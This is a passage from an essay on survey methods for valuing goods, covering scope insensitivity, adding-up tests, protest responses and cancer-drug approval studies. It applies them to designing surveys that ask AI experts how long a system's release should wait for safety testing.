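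In the same survey, the average first answers were $136 for environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for rescue, although each category was supposed to include the next. Carson replies that people who heard only "environmental services" had little reason to think it included disaster preparedness.

The mean payments imply that the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 are worth $8 in total. For diminishing value to explain this, the value per bird would have to fall about a thousandfold as the netting saves more birds, which is hard to believe of someone who cares about individual birds. Someone who cares only whether waterfowl survive as a population could value all three programmes equally, because even 200,000 deaths would not threaten a population of 8.5 million. But that person should pay far less than $80 a year for any of the programmes.

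People can also seem insensitive to scope because they doubt that the larger benefit is possible. In a survey about preserving horse farms in Kentucky, people valued saving all of them less than saving three quarters, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. AI experts who doubt that any test could settle every safety question might likewise accept the same delay for such a test as for an ordinary one, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that they don't care how good the test is.

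### Passing a scope test is not the same as responding enough

In a scope test, researchers offer a smaller good to one group and a larger good to another, and check whether the second group would pay significantly more. Carson lists over 30 surveys in which people passed, 19 of them about goods with substantial passive-use value. He also describes a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which people valued two rises in the water level highly but cared much less for a further rise, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. These respondents were clearly paying attention to the details rather than assuming that more is better.

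This disproves the claim that people always ignore scope. But passing a scope test means only that the difference is probably not zero. A large enough survey will pass even if the difference is trivial, and a small survey can miss a big difference. Kahneman reported in 1986 that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up those in one small region. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50 percent.

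The US government's survey of damage from the Deepwater Horizon spill is a modern example. BP's well released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Interviewers later visited 3,656 adults across the country and asked them to vote on a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others heard about all of these plus harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

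| One-time tax | For, smaller set of injuries | For, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every price more people voted to prevent the larger set of injuries. The researchers estimated that the average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153, or 12 percent more, to prevent the larger. The survey therefore passed its scope test. Across 113 million households, the estimate for the larger set comes to $17.2 billion.

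Nobody can say whether 12 percent is enough, because economic theory requires only that people value the larger set at least as much as the smaller one. The dolphins, corals and turtles may be worth another $17 to the average household, or people may respond to the most appealing animal on a list and largely ignore the rest. Kahneman and colleagues raised the second explanation as an objection to an earlier survey by Carson's team, in which people offered more to help two species of fish along with bald eagles and peregrine falcons than to help the fish alone. The birds could account for the whole difference in that survey, as the dolphins could in the Gulf survey.

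A scope test of this kind would be difficult with AI experts because there are so few of them. The differences in the Gulf table average about five percentage points, but with 200 experts in two equal groups, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points. Researchers would therefore have to compare a very good test with a very poor one to detect an effect of scope.

### The adding-up test

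Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, complained that researchers test whether the response to scope is statistically significant but not whether it is large enough. Only three of the surveys they reviewed provided the data to judge the latter.

The adding-up test, which the economist Peter Diamond had proposed in the 1990s, does require a particular size. If *A* and *B* are two parts of a programme and *W* is what a person would pay, then, apart from a correction for the money already spent on *A*,

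$$W(A + B) = W(A) + W(B \mid A)$$

The last term is what the person would pay for *B* when they already have *A*, so it accounts for diminishing value. If eight clean lakes make a ninth less important, *W*(*B* | *A*) will be small, and the two sides should still match.

For an AI survey, *A* could be a test for deception and *B* a test of whether the system can evade monitoring. Suppose one group of experts would wait twelve months for both tests, and another would wait eight months for the deception test alone. A third group is told that the system has already spent eight months in deception testing and is asked how much longer it should wait for the monitoring test. This group should say four months, the difference between the first two answers. If they say ten, the separate answers total eighteen months instead of twelve, and a regulator could get a 50% longer delay just by asking about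 the tests separately.

The third answer is hard to get. Nobody in the bird study had valued saving 198,000 more birds after already saving 2,000. According to Carson, Diamond could apply the test there only by assuming, in effect, that people don't mind whether a programme saves birds from oil or just adds the same number to the population. Many people would mind, so the predicted amount is unreliable.

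Desvousges and his co-authors also judged the response to scope too small in a 2009 water pollution survey by David Chapman's team. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied that this criticism was invalid because the critics had misinterpreted the survey. By then the critics had run their own test, reported in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015). They asked respondents to value each part of a package of water improvements, assuming the earlier parts were already in place, and the sum of these values did not match the value of the whole package.

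The economist John Whitehead reanalysed their data in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates* and noted that support barely fell as the price rose, so the estimates depended heavily on the statistical method. In two of three further estimates, the value of the whole did not differ significantly from the sum of the values of its parts. That weakens the original result but does not show that the values add up, because noisy data can hide a real gap. The exchange continued for years, and Whitehead (2024) admitted one mistake, said that correcting it left the conclusions unchanged, and disputed eleven others that the critics alleged.

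The adding-up test is still the better test in principle, because it can distinguish a weak response to scope from an adequate one. But it needs at least three groups of respondents and precise estimates from each. Desvousges's team could sample the general public and still got data too noisy to settle the argument, and data from a survey of a few hundred AI experts would be noisier.

### Small probabilities

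With small risks, theory does say roughly how large the response should be. If a programme lowers a person's chance of dying by a small amount Δ*p*, the person should pay about

$$W \approx V \times \Delta p$$

where *V* is the rate at which they trade money for safety. The payment is too small to make them noticeably poorer, so *V* stays almost constant, and twice the reduction in risk should be worth nearly twice as much.

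People's answers fall far short of this. Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey on chlorinated drinking water in which the risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600 times as much. The amount people said they would pay to remove the risk rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times as much. Respondents therefore valued each prevented death about 150 times as much when the risk was small. Carson's list of successful scope tests includes a drinking-water survey that appears to be the same one. Both he and Kahneman could cite it because the response to the larger risk was significant but far too small.

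James Hammitt and John Graham concluded in 1999 that the amounts people say they would pay to reduce a risk generally fail to rise in proportion to the reduction. In 2001, Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham reported that visual aids such as an array of dots made these amounts more sensitive to the size of the risk. This suggests that the mismatch arises partly because people find small numbers hard to imagine. If respondents understood the numbers but answered from their feelings about the danger, visual aids would help less.

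An AI survey involves two probabilities, the chance that the system is dangerous and the chance that the test would reveal it. Experts need not wait longer when danger is more likely, since a higher chance of danger can make a test less valuable. Their answers are easier to interpret when the chance of detection changes. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and would release it unless a test found a problem. A test that catches 30 percent of dangerous systems would prevent a disaster in 3 cases out of 100, and one that catches 90 percent would prevent it in 9. If every month of delay is equally bad, an expert who would wait four months for the weaker test should wait twelve for the stronger. Experts who answered four and five months would have noticed the difference between the tests but given it far too little weight.

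### Whether expertise helps

No one appears to have published a scope test on AI specialists, and none of the surveys on Carson's list seems to have sampled professional experts. Perhaps the nearest is a survey about waterfowl hunting trips in Montana, which found that the number of birds made a significant difference. Hunters know from experience what a few more ducks add to a trip. AI experts have seen many tests but no catastrophe, so their experience should help them more in judging a test's quality than its importance.

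Statistical training may not help much either. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Kahneman found that research psychologists, who use statistics in their work, trusted results from small samples too much. Kahneman and colleagues treat this as the same neglect of quantity that makes people ignore the number of birds. An AI researcher could calculate the value of a test correctly and still answer a survey question from an impression of how worrying the system sounds.

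Letting people compare the options is more promising. In the bird study, each respondent saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the study, said in a foreword to the 2010 edition that this is harder for people than shopping, because shoppers can see the alternatives. In a choice experiment, an expert would see a test that catches 30 percent of dangerous systems beside one that catches 90 percent, and would almost certainly notice the difference.

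But people who notice a quantity may still use it wrongly. When Kahneman and Ritov varied both the species and the size of its decline, respondents added the size of the decline to their liking for the animal. They should have multiplied the two, since a steep decline matters more in a species they care about. Experts might make the same mistake with danger and detection. If a system is certainly harmless, a better test for harm is worth no delay, but someone who adds the two considerations will still value the better test. The basic choice model also adds attributes, so it would fit these answers perfectly, and researchers would miss the mistake unless they also estimated an interaction between danger and detection.

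### One percent or twenty-five percent

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the project, quotes a sceptic who thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance, and who called both "too damn high".

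That looks like an extreme case of scope insensitivity. With a world population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is 48 million at 1 percent and 1.2 billion at 25 percent. Yet the remark makes sense if the policy is a single yes/no decision. Suppose a measure would remove the danger at a cost *C*, and the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. The measure is worth taking whenever

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

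If it did as much harm as five million deaths, the threshold would be about 0.1 percent. Both probabilities are well above that, so the right decision is the same for both.

The argument no longer works if the question is how much to give up. If each month of delay does harm *c*, the longest delay worth accepting to remove the danger is *pL*/*c*, which is 25 times longer at 25 percent than at 1 percent. But if the safety work takes eighteen months and both limits are longer than that, society should wait eighteen months in either case. A survey that offered delays of no more than two years would get a yes to every question at both probabilities. The researcher might diagnose scope insensitivity when the delays offered were too short to reveal the difference.

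Follow-up questions could distinguish a threshold from a bias. Researchers could ask whether a long delay would be worth it to lower the chance from 25 percent to 1 percent. Both figures are "too damn high", but the reduction would prevent more than a billion expected deaths, and an expert who saw no value in it would be making a serious mistake. Researchers could also ask the same person about 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. Someone with a threshold will eventually stop accepting the delay, while someone reacting to the image of billions of deaths may never stop. Each expert would have to answer several of these questions, because if thresholds differ from person to person, the share in favour will rise smoothly with the probability even though no individual's answers do.

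The sceptic was probably describing a threshold, since the remark was about the policy response and another sceptic in the project called a 1 percent risk high. Someone who reasons this way would not accept a delay for a test that could only raise the estimate from 1 percent to 25 percent, because the policy would stay the same. They might wait for a test that could lower the estimate to 0.01 percent, because it might show that the system is safe enough to release.

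## People who refuse the trade: protest answers

Some respondents refuse the trade altogether. In February 1998, the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an e-mail asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which contained a lethal poison. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would get a million francs, or $220,000 according to *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011). Of the 64 people who answered, 33 said they would not take a pill.

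Economists can read such a refusal as a price. If a person trades risk for money at a steady rate, turning down a sum *r* for a chance *p* of death means that they value their life at more than

$$\frac{r}{p} = \frac{\$220{,}000}{10^{-9}} = \$220 \text{ trillion}$$

That was about seven times the world's annual output. Estimates of the value of a life usually run from $1.7 million to $7 million, and even at $7 million a person should swallow the pill for one cent. Innumeracy is an unlikely explanation, since 84 percent of the subjects had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

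The refusers may have been very averse to risk. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, found utility curves under which someone with an ordinary value of life would refuse the pill. But these curves require extreme risk aversion. Under one, a coin toss that pays either $100 or $200 is worth only $110.30. Under another, it is worth a sensible $149.98, but an even chance of winning $1 million is worth only about $69,000. No such curve explains the subjects who would refuse however many harmless pills there were. As the chance of death shrinks towards zero, the offer approaches a free $220,000, so anyone who puts a finite value on their life should eventually accept.

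Some people who refused would have accepted more money, and said that the sum was too small to change their lives. When Chanel repeated the question in 2009, 77 of 120 people refused. Of the 57 who answered both times, 15 had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no, and 9 of the 15 had had a child in the meantime. One, newly married with twins, said, "fully happy and I want nothing more". That is a good reason to refuse, and an analyst who attributed every refusal to confusion would miss it.

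The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take a survey on the future of AI that was sent to about 20,000 researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich wanted careful analysis of each risk and doubted that most respondents had done any. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk of extinction is a concern.

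The pill refusers at least appear in the results as noes, while Dietterich does not appear at all. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, is also missing, but she ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work. A response rate counts both simply as nonrespondents. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, shared some of Dietterich's objections but only regretted taking part afterwards, so his answers are in the data.

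### How researchers find protests

Researchers usually ask people who would not pay why they refused. They treat "I can't afford it" as a genuine willingness to pay of zero, and "the polluter should pay" as a protest. In a choice experiment, they also ask people who pick the no-change option every time why they did so.

Which answers count as protests is a matter of judgement. Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*, pooled ten surveys with 22,049 respondents. Protesters made up 13.7 percent of the sample overall, but 3.1 percent in a survey on the safety of chicken fillets and 55.7 percent in one on protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water. Only some of the surveys counted people as protesters if they answered "don't know" when asked for their reason. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent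 valuation* gives a figure of about 20 percent across many studies.

*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) reviewed 254 samples from 157 studies. Entrance fees provoked more protests than other ways of paying, but many survey features made no significant difference. Most of the studies did not properly report how they identified protesters or handled their answers, so any average protest rate is rough.

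It is also unclear whether choice experiments avoid the problem. In the ten pooled surveys, people were about 12 percentage points less likely to protest in a choice experiment than in a contingent valuation survey, other things being equal. But Meyerhoff and Liebe's *Do protest responses to a contingent valuation question and a choice experiment differ?* (2008) compared the two methods in a single survey on German forests and found no clear pattern. The second comparison is more convincing because it used the same good for both methods.

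People who knew more about the good being valued protested slightly less often, which is mildly encouraging for a survey of experts. But Dietterich knew the subject very well and could see what the questions assumed.

Questioning only people who say no misses some protesters. In *Distinguishing protest responses*, which concerns animal welfare, 32 percent of participants protested, but most of these protesters were willing to pay something, and many gave moral reasons. Similarly, an AI expert might think it outrageous that companies choose their own release dates but still vote for a twelve-month delay because it is the closest option to what they want.

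A check that flags people who always choose the status quo would treat the two sides of the AI debate differently. If developers may release when they like, "release now" is the status quo. The check would then flag an expert who rejects every pause, but not one who always picks the longest delay because the survey offers no ban. If the law already required a long test, the check would flag the second expert instead.

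### Drop them, count them or model them

Suppose a researcher knows how 100 experts would answer at each of four delays, and 20 of them reject the terms of the question. Of the other 80, 72 would accept a delay of three months, 56 would accept six months, 40 would accept twelve months and 20 would accept twenty-four months. The median delay that experts would accept depends on how the researcher treats the 20 who reject the question.

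| Treatment of the 20 | Yes at 3 months | Yes at 6 | Yes at 12 | Yes at 24 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 70% | 50% | 25% | 12 months |
| Count all as no | 72% | 56% | 40% | 20% | about 8 months |
| Count all as yes | 92% | 76% | 60% | 40% | 18 months |
| Count 10 as no and 10 as yes | 82% | 66% | 50% | 30% | 12 months |

Analysts usually drop protesters, which leaves the median unbiased only if protesters would otherwise have answered like everyone else. Mørkbak and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would. In their data, older people and people with children at home protested more often, so dropping protesters changes the make-up of the sample.

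Counting refusals as noes is the cautious choice when the risk is that people overstate what they would pay, as in the Exxon Valdez survey. With AI delay, neither a low nor a high estimate is cautious, because too low a figure could lead to a dangerous system being released and too high a figure could keep a useful one off the market.

In the last row of the table, the refusers split evenly, and the median is twelve months with or without them. A regulator would not learn from the median that a fifth of the experts thought no delay was acceptable or no delay was long enough. The mean does not solve this problem, because a single person who claims an infinite value makes the average infinite, as Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*

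The researcher can instead include the refusers in the model:

$$\text{share saying yes to a delay } D = b + (1 - a - b)\,S(D)$$

Here *a* is the share of experts who refuse every delay, *b* is the share who accept any delay, and *S*(*D*) is the share of the remaining experts who accept a delay of *D*. In the last row *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and *S*(12) is 0.5, so half of all the experts accept a twelve-month delay. With a choice experiment, analysts can use a latent class model, which estimates how many groups with different weights best explain the choices and how likely each person is to belong to each group. One group might care only about delay.

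The advantage is that *a* and *b* become results themselves. If 200 experts responded and the follow-up questions correctly identified the refusers, a share of 10 percent would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

### Values that people will not trade

People who would refuse the pill at any odds have what psychologists call a protected value, which they will not trade for any amount of anything else. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca explained these values as absolute rules about actions, not judgements about consequences. For instance, people who want to protect forests may refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would make no difference to the forests. An AI expert with a rule against releasing systems that nobody understands might consider three months and three years equally irrelevant.

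Philip Tetlock's research helps explain why just asking about a trade-off can cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money, and tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other. Tetlock and his colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver for two dying boys.

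When the choice was between two boys, readers were less outraged if the administrator had thought long and hard (3.18 on a seven-point scale) than if he had decided quickly (4.37). When the choice was between a boy and money, long thought raised their outrage from 3.23 to 4.48. Even when he saved the boy, readers were more outraged if he had thought for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51).

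Stated-preference surveys require experts to think at length about a trade-off. A survey that described the harm from an AI delay as lost revenue would ask experts to weigh money against lives. More experts might be willing to answer if it described the harm as patients dying while they wait for a drug the system would have helped find. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a tragic or routine one. But lost revenue and patient deaths are different harms, and the researcher has to describe the harms a delay would really cause, even if experts find others easier to discuss.

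What counts as taboo also varies between groups. In another experiment by Tetlock's team, proposals to allow trade in things like votes and body organs outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the libertarians, of whom there were only 12. Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, argue that scientific communities have sacred values too, such as the belief that claims about nature can be tested objectively. One AI expert might treat freedom of research as sacred, while another might feel that way about the principle that nobody may risk everyone's lives.

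Many people who first refuse a trade become willing to consider it when questioned. Baron and Leshner asked people whether any benefit could justify acts such as wiping out a species of fish, then asked them to think of a benefit that would. The share of "never" answers fell from 48 to 34 percent. For acts where the researchers did not ask people to think of such a benefit, the share barely changed, from 46 to 47 percent.

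Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". In another of their experiments, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said they would accept no risk at all of a particular harm, such as deaths from allergic reactions. Yet they approved the wheat in 43 percent of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in about 8 percent when the chance was one in ten.

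That seems a little too strong, because a good interviewer can probably get a usable answer from some refusers, but not from most. About seven in ten of the people who answered "never" kept that answer when asked for a counterexample. Some of those who changed their answers may have done so to oblige, since the instructions hinted that large enough benefits might exist. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* describes an experiment in which changes of wording that swayed other people had no effect on those with strong protected values. In the pill experiment, far more people moved towards refusal over eleven years than away from it.

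### Experts who want a ban and experts who reject any pause

An AI expert who says yes to every delay on offer may be protesting, and so may one who says no to them all. The first may think that no company has the right to build such a system, and the second may object that the survey is premised on a danger nobody has demonstrated.

People who refuse the trade may also be reporting their values accurately. Suppose two experts think that waiting would remove the danger entirely and that each month of delay leads to 10,000 deaths. If the first puts the chance that the system kills all eight billion people at 25 percent, waiting would prevent two billion expected deaths and be worthwhile for up to 200,000 months, or nearly 17,000 years. If the second puts the chance at one in ten million, waiting would prevent 800 expected deaths and be worthwhile for only about two days. If a survey offered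 delays of three to twenty-four months, each expert's best choice would lie at one end of the range, which economists call a corner solution. The survey could not distinguish either expert from a protester.

Other experts may believe that delay teaches nothing. Someone who thinks only deployment reveals a system's real harms would rightly refuse to wait for tests. A supporter of a ban may have just as little faith in tests, but would still accept a delay because it keeps the system off the market. For this person delay is a benefit, so the usual calculation no longer works. With a weight of 1.2 on certainty and +0.1 on each month of delay, their calculated willingness to wait is minus twelve months.

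This is the best argument for dropping such answers. A negative wait is meaningless, and an expert who wants the system banned has no exchange rate between delay and knowledge for the survey to measure. But a regulator also needs to know how much experts disagree about whether to make the trade at all. If the researcher drops everyone at the two extremes, the median describes only the experts who agree that some delay might be worthwhile and that some delay would be too long, so calling it the view of AI experts would be misleading.

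A better approach is to keep the refusers, report them separately and find out what they meant. Researchers could ask whether the expert would want the test results before release if the tests took no time at all. A no suggests that the results would make no difference to the expert. They could ask supporters of a ban whether they would accept release in fifty years if every test came back clean, which would distinguish those who want a very long delay from those who would never allow release. And they could ask opponents of any pause about a delay of one day, since Baron and Leshner found that people are often willing to trade when the amounts are small.

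Researchers should publish their rules for classifying these answers before collecting any. Otherwise, in the example above, they could choose any median from eight to eighteen months by reclassifying 20 people. The invitation could also include a one-line form for people who decline, asking whether they object to the questions or don't have time. Dietterich might well have filled it in, though Mitchell probably wouldn't have.

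## Surveys that traded time or money for knowledge: cancer drugs and the Large Hadron Collider

Drug regulators already decide how much delay better evidence is worth. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval route that lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition before showing that patients live longer or feel better. The company only has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as slower tumour growth that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, which sometimes fails to appear. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* describes how the FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer after one trial in which it slowed the disease. Later trials found that patients lived no longer and suffered more side effects, and the FDA revoked the approval.

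The FDA justifies the route by patients' "willingness to accept less certainty about effectiveness in return for earlier access". *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit* (Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues, 2024) was apparently the first study to measure this trade-off, using a choice experiment. It is the closest published study in form to a survey on AI delay, because respondents traded months of waiting directly against certainty.

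### Choosing between two drugs

Respondents watched a short video and imagined that they had an incurable cancer and that two new drugs, A and B, were still in trials. They then answered 12 questions, choosing A or B each time. Five attributes described each situation:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy on current treatment | 6 months, 1 year, 2 years, 3 years |
| Ability to function on current treatment | four levels, from able to do light work to completely disabled |
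| Effect on cancer growth | growth held back for 1, 3 or 5 extra months |
| Certainty of living 1 to 5 months longer | very low (no evidence), low (weak evidence), moderate (some evidence), high (strong evidence) |
| Time until FDA approval | none, 6 months, 1 year, 2 years |

A pilot with 77 people gave the researchers a first estimate of the weights, and software used it to choose the 40 most informative questions. The researchers left out questions in which one drug was plainly better or the wait was longer than the patient had to live, such as a one-year wait for someone imagining six months of life. Each respondent answered ten of the 40 questions and two attention checks, one with an obviously better drug and one that repeated an earlier question.

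In July 2023 the researchers contacted 3,427 people through an online panel. Of these, 1,382 had had cancer or had a close friend or relative who had, and 998 of them finished the survey. The researchers dropped 128 people who finished in less than 40 percent of the median time, which left 870. Including those 128 would have made almost no difference to the estimates.

Only 75 percent gave the same answer to the repeated question, which is what one would see if everybody had an 85 percent chance each time of picking the drug they usually preferred. Random-utility models allow for that much inconsistency.

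### Twenty-two months or thirty?

The analysts used a mixed logit model, which lets the weights differ from person to person. Moving from very low to low certainty had an average weight of 1.13, and moving from very low to high certainty had a weight of 2.61. An extra year of waiting had a weight of −1.04.

Forrest and colleagues used these estimates to calculate willingness to wait, the marginal rate of substitution between certainty and delay. On average, people would wait 7.86 months to go from no evidence to weak evidence, 16.34 months to go from none to some evidence, and 21.68 months to go from none to strong evidence. The last figure is the main result and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 17.61 to 25.74 months.

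Dividing the printed weights gives a different answer:

$$\frac{2.61}{1.04} \times 12 \approx 30 \text{ months}$$

The gap changes the predicted share of people who would wait two years for strong evidence rather than take an unproven drug today. That share is about 63 percent with the printed weights, but slightly less than half if the average limit is 21.68 months.

No single weight for delay reconciles the figures. A wait of 21.68 months for strong evidence implies a weight of about −1.44 a year, whereas 7.86 months for weak evidence implies about −1.73. The most likely explanation is that the model also contains interactions, which let the weights change with the patient's health. For example, people minded waiting less when they imagined being fitter or having longer to live. The printed weight can therefore describe one reference patient, while the published wait is an average over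 patients in different states of health. The printed weights alone are not enough to reproduce the waits, and the formula for them is in the paper's appendix. Anyone who wants to use the number for another purpose should start from the full model.

Respondents were willing to wait longer for stronger evidence, so they were clearly paying attention to how much certainty they would get. This ordering is more reassuring than the exact size of the results.

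### What "certainty" meant

The highest level of certainty read, "High certainty you will live 1 to 5 months longer", followed by a statement that strong evidence linked cancer growth to life expectancy. This describes a drug that almost certainly works, so a respondent who chose it may have cared about strong evidence, or may just have wanted the drug with the better chance of working.

In real life, waiting for a trial means waiting for an answer that may be no. Suppose a drug has a chance *p* of adding *b* months of life, and its side effects are as bad as losing *h* months. A patient who takes it today expects to gain *pb* − *h*, or zero if that is negative and they refuse the drug. A patient who sees the trial result first will take the drug only if it works, and so expects to gain *p*(*b* − *h*). Before counting the cost of the wait, the answer is worth

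$$p(b-h) - \max(0,\; pb-h)$$

If *p* is 0.4, *b* is 3 and *h* is 1, knowing the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 months of life. A drug already known to work would give the patient 2 months, 1.8 more than the uncertain drug. Someone who read the survey question as a choice between these two drugs would therefore value the evidence three times too highly. If the drug had no side effects and cost nothing, the answer would be worth nothing, because the patient would take the drug anyway.

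A survey about AI could easily make the same mistake. "Wait six months for a system that tests have shown to be safe" promises a good result, but a regulator has to decide whether to "wait six months for tests that will show whether the system is safe." Splitting the attributes more finely helps only if the wording also changes. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, an Australian survey about drugs for rare diseases, separates the size of the benefit from the strength of the evidence, but it still defines the higher level of evidence as people being confident that the drug works.

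Leaving the outcome open creates a different problem, because people guess what it will be. Mickle, Simbulan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer*, asked 103 Canadians who had been treated for early-stage cancer to choose between a standard treatment with a known survival rate and a new one whose survival rate was "not yet known". In the first 30 surveys, nearly everyone chose the new treatment when the standard one kept 25 percent of patients alive for five years, and nearly everyone rejected it when the standard one kept 90 percent alive. At 50 percent they were indifferent, as if "not yet known" meant about half. An AI expert who reads that nobody knows whether a system is dangerous will also guess a probability, so the researcher needs to ask for it.

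### The attribute that could not matter

Forrest and colleagues report that a drug's effect on cancer growth had no significant influence on choices (coefficient 0.02). They conclude that slower growth did not make up for uncertainty about survival. That would be a serious criticism of accelerated approval, which relies on this kind of effect.

The design can't support that conclusion. According to the attribute descriptions, *both* drugs held back cancer growth by the same amount (one, three or five months). An attribute that two options share adds the same amount to both scores and drops out of the comparison, so a respondent who cared only about cancer growth could not have shown it. The survey could reveal only whether the amount of slowing changed how people weighed certainty or waiting, and found no sign that it did.

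In the Canadian survey, the two treatments did differ in how well they held the cancer back. Each 25-point rise in the share of patients free of progression after two years multiplied the odds of choosing the new treatment by 1.55. The patients had early-stage disease and the team included staff of the drug company AstraZeneca, so the results may not carry over to the incurable cancers in the American survey. Still, the difference in design is enough to explain why only the Canadian survey found an effect.

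### Would people wait as long as the trials take?

Forrest and colleagues compare the stated waits with the time needed to collect survival data, which they put at 11 to 19 months. They estimate that measuring survival instead of cancer growth takes about 11 months longer. Since people would wait nearly 22 months, the paper suggests that the FDA may be underestimating patients' patience.

However, 22 months is the wait for someone who starts with no evidence at all. By law the surrogate endpoint has to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and researchers usually find a weak to moderate link between such endpoints and survival. The published waits imply much less patience from those starting points:

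| Evidence available at early approval | Stated wait for strong evidence | Long enough for an 11-month delay? | For a 19-month delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 months | Yes | Yes |
| Weak | 13.8 months | Yes | No |
| Some | 5.3 months | No | No |

(The middle figure is the difference between two of the published waits.) Whether the FDA is too hasty therefore depends largely on how good the early evidence was, which varies from drug to drug. The same would be true of AI. If a developer has already run good tests, an expert might wait only a few weeks for an outside laboratory to repeat them, but a year for tests of a system that nobody had tested.

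### What early approval gained and cost

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of accelerated approval on patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65. (Huseyin Naci also co-wrote the choice experiment.) Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of these patients received cancer drugs early, for 90 uses. Early access gained them an estimated 76,164 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 per year of life. American analysts commonly regard $100,000 to $150,000 as good value.

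That is about five months of life per patient on average, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses that had no proven survival benefit, and 17 percent took them for uses that the FDA later withdrew. The model counted gains even when they weren't statistically significant and ignored harm from side effects, so it probably overstates the benefit of early approval. However, an industry-sponsored study of all American patients estimated the gain at 263,000 years.

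If the FDA had made everybody wait for survival data, it would have spared tens of thousands of people a useless treatment, but it would also have delayed the three approvals that mattered most. We can learn little about that dilemma from the choice experiment, because every drug in it offered the same one to five months of extra life. Respondents never had to consider a drug that would probably do nothing but might be a breakthrough. AI experts may well see a new system that way, and a survey that described its benefits only as "moderate" would leave out the case in which delay does the most harm.

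For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer, 13 of whom had metastatic disease. The possibility of a breakthrough came up repeatedly. The women were most willing to accept uncertainty when no other treatment was left or when the drug might transform their prospects. For a drug that would only compete with existing ones, they wanted proof first. One woman with early-stage cancer said she would not "sit around for 6 months and wait for more data", and another called the idea of waiting for certainty a "fallacy".

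These answers make a single average wait seem less useful. The same woman might wait two years for evidence on a fifth similar chemotherapy but not wait at all for evidence on her last option. Researchers could account for this in a choice experiment by varying the size of the possible benefit and the alternatives available. For AI, the alternatives attribute might be whether existing systems already do most of what the new one would do.

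Several women also questioned the choice itself, saying that taking an unproven drug amounted to being in a clinical trial. Some thought willing patients should have access without the FDA approving the drug for everyone. An AI developer could likewise release a system to a few thousand users while tests continued. If a survey offers only full release or a full stop, an expert who favours a limited release has to misreport their view.

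The cost of a year of life also depends on how long early access lasts. It fell from $263,371 to $178,728 when Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. In practice, the FDA often left ineffective drugs on the market longer than that. Breast cancer drugs that did not extend life kept their accelerated approval for 36 months on average, compared with 16 months for those that did.

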